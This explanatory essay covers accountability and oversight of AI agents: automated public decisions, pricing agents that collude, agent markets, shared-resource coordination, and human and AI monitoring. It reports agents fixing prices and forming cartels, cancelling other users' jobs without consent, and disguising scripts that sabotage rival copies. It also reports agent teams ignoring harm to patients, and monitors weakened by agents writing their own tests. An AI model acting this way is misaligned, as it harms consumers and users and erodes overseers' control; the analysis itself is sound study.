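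Many legal systems also require public bodies to give reasons, so that people can decide whether to appeal. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis of SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because nobody outside could verify how it chose its targets. AI agents make the duty to give reasons easier to satisfy on paper, because a language model can write fluent reasons for any refusal, whether or not the decision was based on them.

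Courts can review an agency's decisions only if somebody brings a case and the agency doesn't avoid a ruling. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's appeals tribunal, repeatedly found Robodebt debts unlawful. The department did not appeal, which kept the question out of the higher courts, and it went on sending debts to everyone else. It conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato. Dutch parents did reach the highest administrative court, but it upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

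The most specific limit is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if a contract requires such processing, the person explicitly consents, or national or EU law authorises it with suitable safeguards.

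For years an organisation could hope to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023. A woman had been refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 could cover a risk score that an official receives without explanation and routinely follows, although the court was not ruling on a public body.

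In a February 2025 case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month, the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

The exception for national laws matters most to public bodies, because a state that wants to automate can often write the authorisation itself. The law must include safeguards, which courts can examine, but governments can also loosen the rules. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most fully automated decisions as long as people are told about them and can contest them before a human, and keeps the stricter rule mainly for sensitive data such as health records. That protection starts after the decision, so it helps only people who have the time and confidence to object, and only if the official who hears them can do more than repeat the software's answer.

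## What happens when agents trade mainly with one another?

Unlike benefit claimants, shoppers can usually go elsewhere if a seller treats them badly. That protection depends on competition, which may stop when sellers' agents constantly monitor one another's prices, even if nobody tells the agents to stop competing.

### How many sellers can hold a price?

Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, by reacting to one another. If several equally good hotels on one street all charge a high rate, any one of them could charge a dollar less and fill up with the others' guests. But the others would notice and cut their own rates, ending the high profits. So each hotel weighs a brief extra profit from undercutting against its share of the high profits later.

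In the standard version of this argument, n equal sellers share a profit of π in each period while they all keep the high price. A seller who undercuts takes practically all of π once, and after that the others match the cut and nobody earns anything. The weight a seller puts on next-period profit, compared with profit now, is δ, a number between 0 and 1. Keeping the price up is worth

π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n × (1 − δ))

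and undercutting is worth π, so the high price can hold if

**δ ≥ 1 − 1/n**

Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent a year and the hotels set their rates once a year. Then δ is 1 ÷ 1.1, or 0.909, and at most 11 hotels can hold the price. If 11 hotels share $110,000 a year, each gets $10,000 a year. Starting now, that income has a present value of $110,000, the same amount an undercutter would take in the first year. With a twelfth hotel, each share falls to $9,167 a year, which has a present value of about $100,800, so a hotel would make more by undercutting.

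If the hotels change their rates daily, an undercutter gets all the street's guests for only a day. In the 11-hotel example, it takes about $300 and gives up a share worth about $105,000. The limit rises to about 3,800 hotels with daily changes and to about 550,000 with changes every ten minutes, at which point the number of sellers hardly matters.

That removes one obstacle to collusion, but the formula leaves out several others. It assumes everybody sees a price cut at once. If one hotel gives secret discounts and the others need 30 days to notice, the limit falls to about 128, however often they update their public rates. Collusion is even harder when sellers can only guess at cheating from their own sales. Sannikov and Skrzypacz showed in 2007 that very frequent adjustment can then make collusion impossible, because over a short interval a run of bad luck looks the same as a rival's cheating.

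Real sellers are also unequal. With yearly rates, any hotel that gets less than about 9 per cent of the street's profit would undercut, however few competitors it has. High prices also attract newcomers, who must either match them or start the price war. And the formula only shows that sellers could hold a high price once they had reached it. The competitive price, or any price in between, would be just as stable, and sellers would have to settle on the high one without talking to each other.

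### What pricing agents have done

Software can find the high price by trial and error. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues gave two simulated sellers simple learning programs that started with no knowledge of the market and learned to repeat whatever had been profitable. The programs typically ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from competitive profit to monopoly profit. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and then both prices rose again over several rounds. Nobody had programmed this punishment, which the formula depends on. The effect weakened with more sellers, to 64 per cent for three and 56 per cent for four.

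For a while, the reassuring reply was that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would take more than a thousand years at one price change a day.

Language models can overcharge without practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents into a similar market, told each to maximise its user's long-run profit, and let them set prices for 300 rounds. Prices settled well above the competitive level. Small differences in the instructions changed how much the agents overcharged. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales than when they warned against harming profitability. The agents' planning notes mentioned avoiding price wars, and the researchers found that this concern helped keep prices up.

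Later work supports this. A 2026 study by Riemer and colleagues, cited in *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), found that reasoning models colluded tacitly in pricing games even when instructed not to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described a game in which three to eight Claude agents sold goods that cost each of them the same. When given a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on price floors by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without the channel, they watched a public list of prices and matched one another to the penny. Matching prices is weak evidence of collusion, since identical sellers would also charge the same price if they competed fiercely, but the agreed price floors are much stronger evidence.

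An agent can also start a cartel. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported on Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which several agents run competing vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to its three rivals and got them to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year, and Andon Labs thought it had probably realised it was in a simulation.

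People find colluding harder, at least when they can't talk. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) ran laboratory markets in which people chose how much to produce. Pairs of sellers colluded to some extent, groups of three mostly did not, and groups of four or five never did. Anthropic's groups went up to eight, but the two games differ enough that the comparison is only suggestive.

But agents do not always collude. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two sides do best over time if both cooperate but each gains in the moment by cheating, Anthropic's agents could talk to one another and still all cheated at the same time, which ruined their scores. In *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026), four sellers' agents posted prices to four buyers' agents over five rounds. The buyers got 84 per cent of the gains from trade, compared with the 42 to 54 per cent that a competitive price would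 have given them, because the sellers asked for too little. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), a 16-round market with GPT-5.1 agents, competition drove prices below those that human subjects charged.

The length of the games is probably part of the explanation. Games of five rounds, or of sixteen when everybody knows the number, leave little future profit to protect, whereas the agents in Fish and colleagues' study had 300 rounds and instructions about the long run. Real shops have no last round, which favours collusion, but laboratory markets also have few sellers, equal costs and prices that everybody can see, and the formula makes collusion easiest under those conditions.

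The best field evidence predates language models and comes from German petrol stations, which began adopting pricing software around 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues found that margins rose at stations with competitors nearby but not at those without. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, so they might have misclassified some stations, but the pattern is what one would expect if the programs had learned to stop undercutting each other.

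### Why competition law struggles

In the United States, the Sherman Act's ban on cartels requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. EU law similarly requires an agreement or a concerted practice. Sellers who only watch one another and match prices break neither rule. Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor, defended this position in 1962, arguing that sellers on the same street cannot help knowing how the others will react, and that a court could hardly order them to set prices as if they didn't.

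The economist Joseph Harrington argued in 2018 that software weakens this defence. A court can test how a pricing program reacts to a thousand price cuts, which it cannot do with a manager, and the law could ban programs that punish rivals for cutting prices. This is a good argument for fixed programs, but it is harder to apply to language models, because a test result might hold only for one version of the model and one set of instructions. Fish and colleagues showed that a harmless-looking phrase in the instructions can change a model's behaviour a lot.

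Agents that exchange messages are in a different legal position from agents that only watch prices. A price floor agreed in writing looks like an ordinary cartel. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm like an employee working under the firm's control, and they reject the defence that no person agreed to anything.

So far, courts have mostly dealt with people who used software to coordinate prices. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers and writing code to carry out the agreement. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system had messaged travel agencies about a cap on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew about the message and did nothing to distance themselves from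 it could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination.

Liability is harder to establish when sellers merely buy the same product. Hotel guests in Las Vegas sued several casino hotels that licensed pricing software from one company, Cendyn. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against the guests, holding that buying the same software was not in itself a restraint of trade. The guests had not claimed on appeal that the hotels agreed with one another or that the software passed on the hotels' confidential data.

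The US Department of Justice had a stronger case against RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords using private data from their competitors. In November 2025 the two sides proposed a settlement in which RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. Under its terms, RealPage may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and may train its models only on private data at least a year old.

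New York and California both changed their statutes in autumn 2025. New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that pools information from several owners, if they know or recklessly ignore what it does, so a plaintiff need not show that the landlords ever spoke to one another. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. It is unlawful to use one as part of a conspiracy or to coerce someone into adopting its recommendation. The law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because the complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

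All of this is useful against shared software. But if two shops run separate agents that read each other's public prices, the shops share no data and have no contract. Even if both agents ran on the same model and so met California's definition, somebody would still have to prove conspiracy or coercion. Shoppers could pay cartel prices and have nobody to sue.

### Fast offers and better agents

Speed can matter in agent markets even without collusion. The earlier example of a hotel's laundry contract assumed that a firm could answer half an hour late without losing the work. That assumption failed in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere published in 2025. Customers' agents looked for restaurants and home-repair firms, and the firms' agents replied with offers. Every model the researchers tested strongly favoured the first offer to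 arrive, so answering quickly gave a firm 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

A firm that had a person check each offer would lose nearly all its business in such a market, even though roof repairs don't require an answer within a second. The firm would be excluded on speed because of a quirk in how the buyers' agents choose. This should be easy to fix, since a buyer's agent could wait an hour or collect three quotes before reading any. Newer models may no longer choose this way, but as long as agents do, sellers have reason to automate their replies.

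Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 of the company's employees sold one another their belongings through AI agents. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes, and then agents with $100 each posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In one of them, an employee bought the same model of snowboard he already owned.

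Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two versions every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. Opus agents closed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. Across all four versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference.

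The people with weaker agents didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair, against 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. This matters for accountability because people who cannot tell that their agent did badly will not ask anyone to explain it. But Anthropic did not test how the employees would have done haggling for themselves, and some might have done worse than Haiku.

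A second trial suggests that haggling is a smaller problem than agents' poor grasp of what their owners want. For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), which the economist Zoë Hitzig led with colleagues at the company, employees in six offices each gave away a book, and their agents traded to find them one they would like. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of books agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. According to Chen and colleagues, the 201 participants ended up with an average score of 0.55 on their own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable, and 85 per cent of the shortfall came from the agents' misjudging what people wanted. Everything else, including the trading itself, accounted for only about 0.05.

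In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues explain why this should vary between markets. Someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and how soon the money comes, while a buyer cares about the commute, the school, the neighbours, the layout and much else, and cannot list it all. Agents should therefore be better at selling houses than at buying them. If they are right, buyers would be at a disadvantage both because their own agents misunderstand them and because the sellers' agents have an easier job.

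### When the seller knows more

Some goods are hard to judge even after purchase. A driver who pays for a new gearbox usually can't tell whether the old one needed replacing. Economists call these credence goods. Cheating is common in experiments where people trade them, though many people's dislike of cheating helps limit it.

Erlei and Meub replaced the people with GPT-5.1 agents. Four sellers competed for four buyers, who were each equally likely to have a small problem or a big one. Only the seller knew which problem a buyer had. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A buyer gained 10 if the treatment worked.

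Suppose buyers can see which treatment they get, but not which they need. A seller who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one makes a profit of 1 either way and has no reason to lie. The buyer pays 5 on average, always gets the problem fixed, and is left with 5. A rival who charges 3 and 6 has lower prices but earns nothing on the expensive treatment. The rival therefore makes more by giving everyone the cheap one, which fixes half the problems and leaves the buyer with an average of 2. To choose well, the buyer has to compare the sellers' margins, but Erlei and Meub found that GPT-5.1 buyers mostly looked at how low the prices were.

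When the agents met only once, the markets mostly broke down. Over 16 rounds, falling prices drew in most buyers, but sellers kept cheating unless the researchers instructed them to care about the buyers' outcomes too. Letting buyers recognise a seller who had cheated them helped little. A liability rule, which forced sellers to fix the problem, drew in every buyer even in a single round. The simulation enforced that rule automatically, whereas a real driver would have to prove that the garage had fitted the wrong part.

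Erlei and Meub compared the results with a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter in which people played the same game. A far larger share of the agents took part, prices were lower, and buyers kept more of the gains. But sales were much more concentrated among a few sellers, and cheating varied more between sellers, with some cheating constantly and others hardly at all. Rules that made people more honest, such as showing buyers which treatment they had received, often made agents less honest.

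The concentration may come partly from the agents all using the same model. Four copies of GPT-5.1 given the same price list will tend to pick the same seller, whereas four people might choose different ones. Similarly, when Anthropic set 30 agents to build a game together, 18 of them chose the same name for their piece of the project. In a market of such buyers, a seller that is slightly worse by the model's criteria could lose all its customers at once.

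Newer models are harder to fool. Anthropic had agents choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which lied, and did not warn them that any source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent. Buyers with the best model may therefore be reasonably safe from dishonest sellers while other buyers are not, the same inequality as in Project Deal.

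### The same agents under different rules

Chupilkin's sellers who asked for too little were part of a larger comparison, in which he ran the same market under five sets of trading rules with GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85 to supply one. The best outcome is three trades per round, for a total gain of 120.

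| Trading rule | Share of possible gains | Trades per round | Weakest and strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market: everyone submits a sealed price and a program matches them | 88.6% | 2.55 | 63.8% to 100% |
| Continuous double auction: agents arrive one by one and accept or post an offer | 71.5% | 2.42 | 35.2% to 89.1% |
| Sellers post prices, buyers choose | 66.5% | 1.52 | 54.8% to 74.8% |
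| Buyers post prices, sellers choose | 66.2% | 1.41 | 51.1% to 85.8% |
| Bargaining in random pairs, one proposal each | 56.4% | 1.91 | 33.2% to 81.0% |

Changing the market's rules mattered about as much as changing the model, and no model was best under every set of rules. Gemini was perfect in the call market but the worst of the four models in the double auction. Bargaining in pairs, the setup closest to two assistants negotiating over a holiday flat, wasted the most. The prices that pairs agreed on looked fair, and the loss came from pairs that failed to agree. Real agents should waste less, because they can exchange more than one proposal and look for another partner.

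Vernon Smith's experiments from the 1960s on showed that people usually capture nearly all the possible gains from trade in laboratory double auctions. Gode and Sunder (1993) got almost the same result from programs that bid at random but could not trade at a loss. The language models in Chupilkin's study captured 71.5 per cent. Chupilkin gave each agent only one turn per round, which explains some of the gap, but the result is still weak.

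If rules matter this much, they might also protect slower participants. In a simulated prediction market, where traders buy and sell claims about whether an event will happen, Chen and colleagues tested periodic auctions like those Cramton and colleagues proposed for share trading. With simple programmed agents, slow traders lost 3.4 on average under continuous trading and gained 9.2 under periodic auctions. When Claude Sonnet and Haiku did the forecasting for the agents, prices still became more accurate, but slow traders lost 0.83 on average. That trial covered only six simulated markets, so I would not reject the idea on this evidence, but we can't assume that an auction is enough to keep people in the market.

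The rules also affected how much traders gained from having a better agent. The market paid a monitoring program to supply evidence about the events. When it paid only for new evidence, traders with Sonnet earned 12.5 more per run than traders with Haiku. When it paid for every report, the gap shrank to 2.9, within the margin of error. But in the version with simple agents, paying for every report nearly tripled the number of contracts the market settled wrongly.

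### Sharing one resource

Cooperation between sellers' agents hurts shoppers, but everybody needs agents to cooperate when they share a clinic's calendar or a fixed budget. So far they are rather bad at it. Agents can keep a price up by each watching one number, but to share a calendar they have to compare needs that their users have described in words, and then somebody has to act on the comparison.

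Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in 77 scenarios. In each of them several users wanted something from one limited resource. Either a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users, or each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as a share of the best possible outcome:

| Shared resource | One coordinator | One agent per user |
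|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for releasing software fixes before a deadline | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar with urgent patients, whose details arrive over several calls | 85% | 70% |

In a fourth setting, groups shared a food order or a holiday booking, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

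The failures were partly like those of a badly run committee. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group orders, the message with the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had committed before it saw the message. Some agents also interfered with other users' work. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per session, Sonnet 5 did so about once in two sessions, and Opus 5 never did. Sessions with such interference usually produced more value overall, but a researcher whose job is cancelled can still lose a night's work.

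Simple rules helped a great deal. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information even if it came through a relative, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. In the group orders, they blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages. With that block, 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed sessions succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when the sessions were just run again. But no rule worked everywhere. Letting only a designated lead check out made no difference in the group orders. In small groups sharing a computing budget, though, having a lead rank the jobs by value produced better results than the coordinator did.

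These fixes only work if someone has the authority to impose them. A clinic can write rules for its own calendar, but nobody is in charge of all the agents that might contact it. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents that had no way to coordinate competed for places in a job queue and flooded it with up to 30 automatic requests a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Shahidi and colleagues also expect congestion in agent markets. When asking for a quote takes no effort, everyone's agent asks everyone, and a plumber who reads requests personally soon can't find the real ones.

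Agents with conflicting instructions can sabotage one another. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about the others. The copies locked one another out of the system, wrote scripts that kept killing the others' work, and disguised those scripts as harmless. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had shut out the rest. The newer agents often apologised and asked for a human to decide, which helps only if a person is available and has the authority to choose between the users.

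A single coordinator would avoid much of this, and judging by Paliskara and colleagues' numbers, it is the obvious choice for a clinic or a research group. It is much less attractive in a market, because somebody has to own the coordinator, and users with conflicting interests would all have to trust that owner. Rival hotels that let one agent set all their rates for the good of the group would be a cartel.

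## Can people oversee an economy that moves faster than they can read?

When pricing agents settle on a cartel price, or one agent cancels another user's job, the harm continues until somebody notices and stops it. People cannot read everything that fast agents do, but they can choose what to read, set limits in advance and stop the agents when something goes wrong. How well this works depends partly on how much people can read and partly on how carefully they read it.

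### Approval, intervention and audit

People can oversee agents by approving every decision (a person in the loop), by intervening only on exceptions (a person on the loop), or by auditing, which means setting limits beforehand and checking a sample of decisions afterwards. For example, a hotel manager could tell the pricing software never to charge less than $80 or more than $400, then read a sample of the rates at the end of the month. The manager wouldn't approve each rate change, but would still set the limits and be able to change them.

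Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) argue in *The Agentic Economy* that people can stay in charge without performing every task, but need to keep responsibility for the goals, the limits, the interpretation of exceptions and the final override. This is a proposal about how to divide the work, and they note that nobody yet has global data on how often people override agents or how complete the agents' logs are.

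### A million transactions a day

Suppose a payment platform's agents make a million transactions a day, and a person needs three minutes to check one. Checking them all would take 50,000 hours a day, the work of 6,250 people reading for eight hours without a break. At $60 an hour, each check would cost $3, more than 50 times the average x402 payment. If volume grew tenfold, the platform would need 62,500 people.

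An audit needs far fewer. Suppose one transaction in 10,000 has a particular fault, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, so that there are about 100 a day. If p is the share of faulty transactions, a random sample of n contains none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the platform needs

**(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/p**

which comes to about 30,000 transactions, or 1,500 hours of reading. The required sample hardly depends on the volume, so 30,000 would also be enough for ten million transactions a day. More common faults show up much sooner. For a fault in one transaction in 100, the sample is 299 transactions and takes 15 hours.

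But 30,000 transactions are only 3 per cent of the day's total, so the sample will contain about three of the 100 faulty ones. Reviewers will miss the other 97, and will find those three only after the payments have gone through. The platform learns that it has a problem, and perhaps what kind, but customers lose their money unless somebody can reverse the payments. Spreading the sample over 30 days cuts the staff to about six people, but by the end of the month 3,000 faulty payments have gone through.

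People could intervene by reading only the transactions that software flags as possibly faulty. Suppose agents make a million transactions a day, 100 of them faulty, and the software flags 90 per cent of the faulty ones and, by mistake, 1 per cent of the sound ones. People would then have about 10,100 transactions a day to read, 90 of them faulty.

| What people read (illustrative) | Transactions a day | Reviewers | Faulty ones they see, out of 100 |
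|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000,000 | 6,250 | 100 |
| Whatever software flags | 10,100 | 63 | 90 |
| A random sample | 30,000 | 188 | 3 |
| A smaller random sample | 1,000 | 6 | 1 every ten days |

Flagging looks like the best option here, but only because I assumed that the software catches 90 per cent of the faults. Nobody could know that figure without also reading some transactions that the software did not flag. A platform that relies on intervention therefore still needs a random sample of transactions. It also needs reliable records to sample from, which is one reason Delaware's draft bill would require a record of an agent's actions.

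### How well people check

The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. Someone who reads 160 transactions a day, when one in 10,000 is faulty, will see a fault about once every three months. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they do worst. People also tend to accept a machine's recommendation instead of thinking it through, which researchers call automation bias. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to agents, Ben Green concluded in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms lead to rubber-stamping in practice. That matches what happened to Dutch parents whose risk scores reached an official without any explanation.

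*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment that resembles how people now use agents. In it, 34 people approved or refused an agent's actions one by one. Each participant saw seven actions that went beyond the agent's task, and together they approved 96 of these 238 actions, or 40 per cent. The analysis was exploratory and the group was small, but if reviewers on the payment platform did equally badly, 40 faulty transactions a day would get past all 6,250 of them. The reviewers would probably do worse, because the participants saw seven bad actions in one sitting, while a reviewer on the platform might wait months for one.

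In the first sample of 94 people, those who set permission rules for the agent in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. Only 16 people in that sample had written rules, so the true difference could be between about 10 and 40 points, but the result was similar after the researchers added more participants. Ordinary users may not foresee what an agent will try. A bank's lawyers would presumably write better rules, but the experiment did not include any.

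The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they already thought well of AI. Many approval screens also make refusing more work than accepting, with one click to accept and a form to fill in to refuse.

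How often people follow bad advice varies a good deal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public. Participants made an identification, saw AI advice that contradicted it, and could then change their answer. Depending on the group, they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 or 9.0 per cent of the time. These rates are much lower than 40 per cent, but the participants had already committed to an answer, and the study did not measure how often people miss a problem because the software did not flag it. That second error is more dangerous for a reviewer who sees only flagged transactions.

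Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed in 2021 that making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Their participants liked and trusted those designs less than designs that let them rely on the AI. The method also loses most of the time the AI saves, because the reviewer has to redo the work. A firm that drops checks when they cost more than they save, as in the earlier contract example, will drop this one first.

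### When each agent minds its own task

The group of agents that does the work could also do some of the checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents look out for problems beyond their own task. The study compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, and repeated the comparison with five models.

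In the main task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the test showed which goal the agents gave up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 a patient, while a program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people and would miss at least half the cases.

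Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The most capable model did not always have the largest gap. In a second task, where agents ranked news articles and had to choose between views and accuracy, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

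Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described it in 1968 in people who witnessed an emergency. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and so discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover it, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across all five models, a single agent's program caught 24 points more cases than a team's. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. In the news task, this explanation clearly worked only for Opus 4.7.

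Firms run by people have the same weakness. Knight Capital's systems sent staff 97 e-mails about the fault that nearly ruined the company, and nobody took responsibility for acting on them.

Srinivasan and colleagues had agents review one another's work, had the manager review everything, and told the reviewers to look specifically for safety problems. These measures did little, and none reliably closed the gap. A likely reason is that a reviewer that approves one piece of a program still takes no responsibility for the whole. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but not on the news task.

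Putting one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and letting it change any agent's code worked better. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Having the manager write a safety document for everyone before dividing up the work added 15 points on its own, apparently by making the agents more cautious, since they did not test more often. Both measures together added 32 points. Similar measures also made teams' consulting proposals more ethical, at least with Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on that task.

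These results come only from Claude models, on tasks that force a choice between safety and money, and the researchers used the single agent's choice as the standard. Nobody has shown that a safety lead would work as well among agents that belong to competing firms, where no manager can appoint one. Within a firm, though, a manager can read and correct the two-page safety document that sets out what the agents should protect, even when they make a million transactions, far too many for the manager to read.

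### AI that watches AI

Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts instead of reading them all themselves. It had to back each finding with a quotation so that a person could check it quickly. Many companies now monitor agents in a similar way. If an AI monitor costs one cent a check, it can read the platform's million daily transactions for $10,000, whereas people would cost $3 million. Its checking also doesn't become less careful after months without a fault.

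AI companies already use automated monitoring to oversee the agents that write their own software. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports on an analysis, by researchers at Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, of public disclosures. At OpenAI, a reasoning model reviewed about 99.9 per cent of the internal coding traffic, roughly 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people read about thirty summaries a week that had passed through a chain of automatic filters. In both cases, the warning could arrive after the new code was in use.

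The analysis also describes how this kind of oversight can gradually weaken. Agents send reviewers their own explanations of what they did, and reviewers tend to accept them. Agents write the tests as well as the code, so the tests gradually stop covering whatever the agents consistently overlook. When a company switches to a new model, the monitor still compares its behavior with what was normal for the old one. Staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, which seems sensible, but a removed rule may be needed later.

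A monitor built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes. Suppose it misses ten of 100 faulty transactions. An equally accurate monitor with unrelated weaknesses would miss about one of those ten, but a second copy of the same model might miss them all. In a small example of this problem, the AI "chief executive" that Anthropic put above its shopkeeping agent shared the agent's blind spots. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) lists correlated failure among the costs of using many agents. It recommends checking an agent's results against evidence from outside the model instead of asking the agent whether it succeeded. For a payment, that could mean comparing the agent's log with the bank's statement and the supplier's delivery note, neither of which the agent wrote.

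Using different models helps only if a monitor can see what the agent is doing. Much of today's monitoring relies on the text in which a model works out its next steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests new models before release, warned in May 2026 that this advantage might not last. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported from the Institute's tests since then that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

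The Institute tested the most advanced models, not shops or payment platforms, and a platform can still rely on bank records when it can't rely on a model's reasoning. But as volumes grow, firms will depend more on AI monitors, which may be getting worse at their job. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well.

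### How quickly someone can stop it

Noticing a problem is useful only if someone can then stop the agents. OpenAI announced a system for doing this, Control Room, in November 2026. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Every research job has an identification number, and whenever a job asks a model for output, the system running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a monitor orders a stop, the job stops getting output within 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay, which exists because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room breaks down, every request is refused.

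That last feature is sensible, because people most need a halt to work when the rest of the system fails. Like the five-second trading halt in 2010, such a halt relies on decisions that people made in advance.

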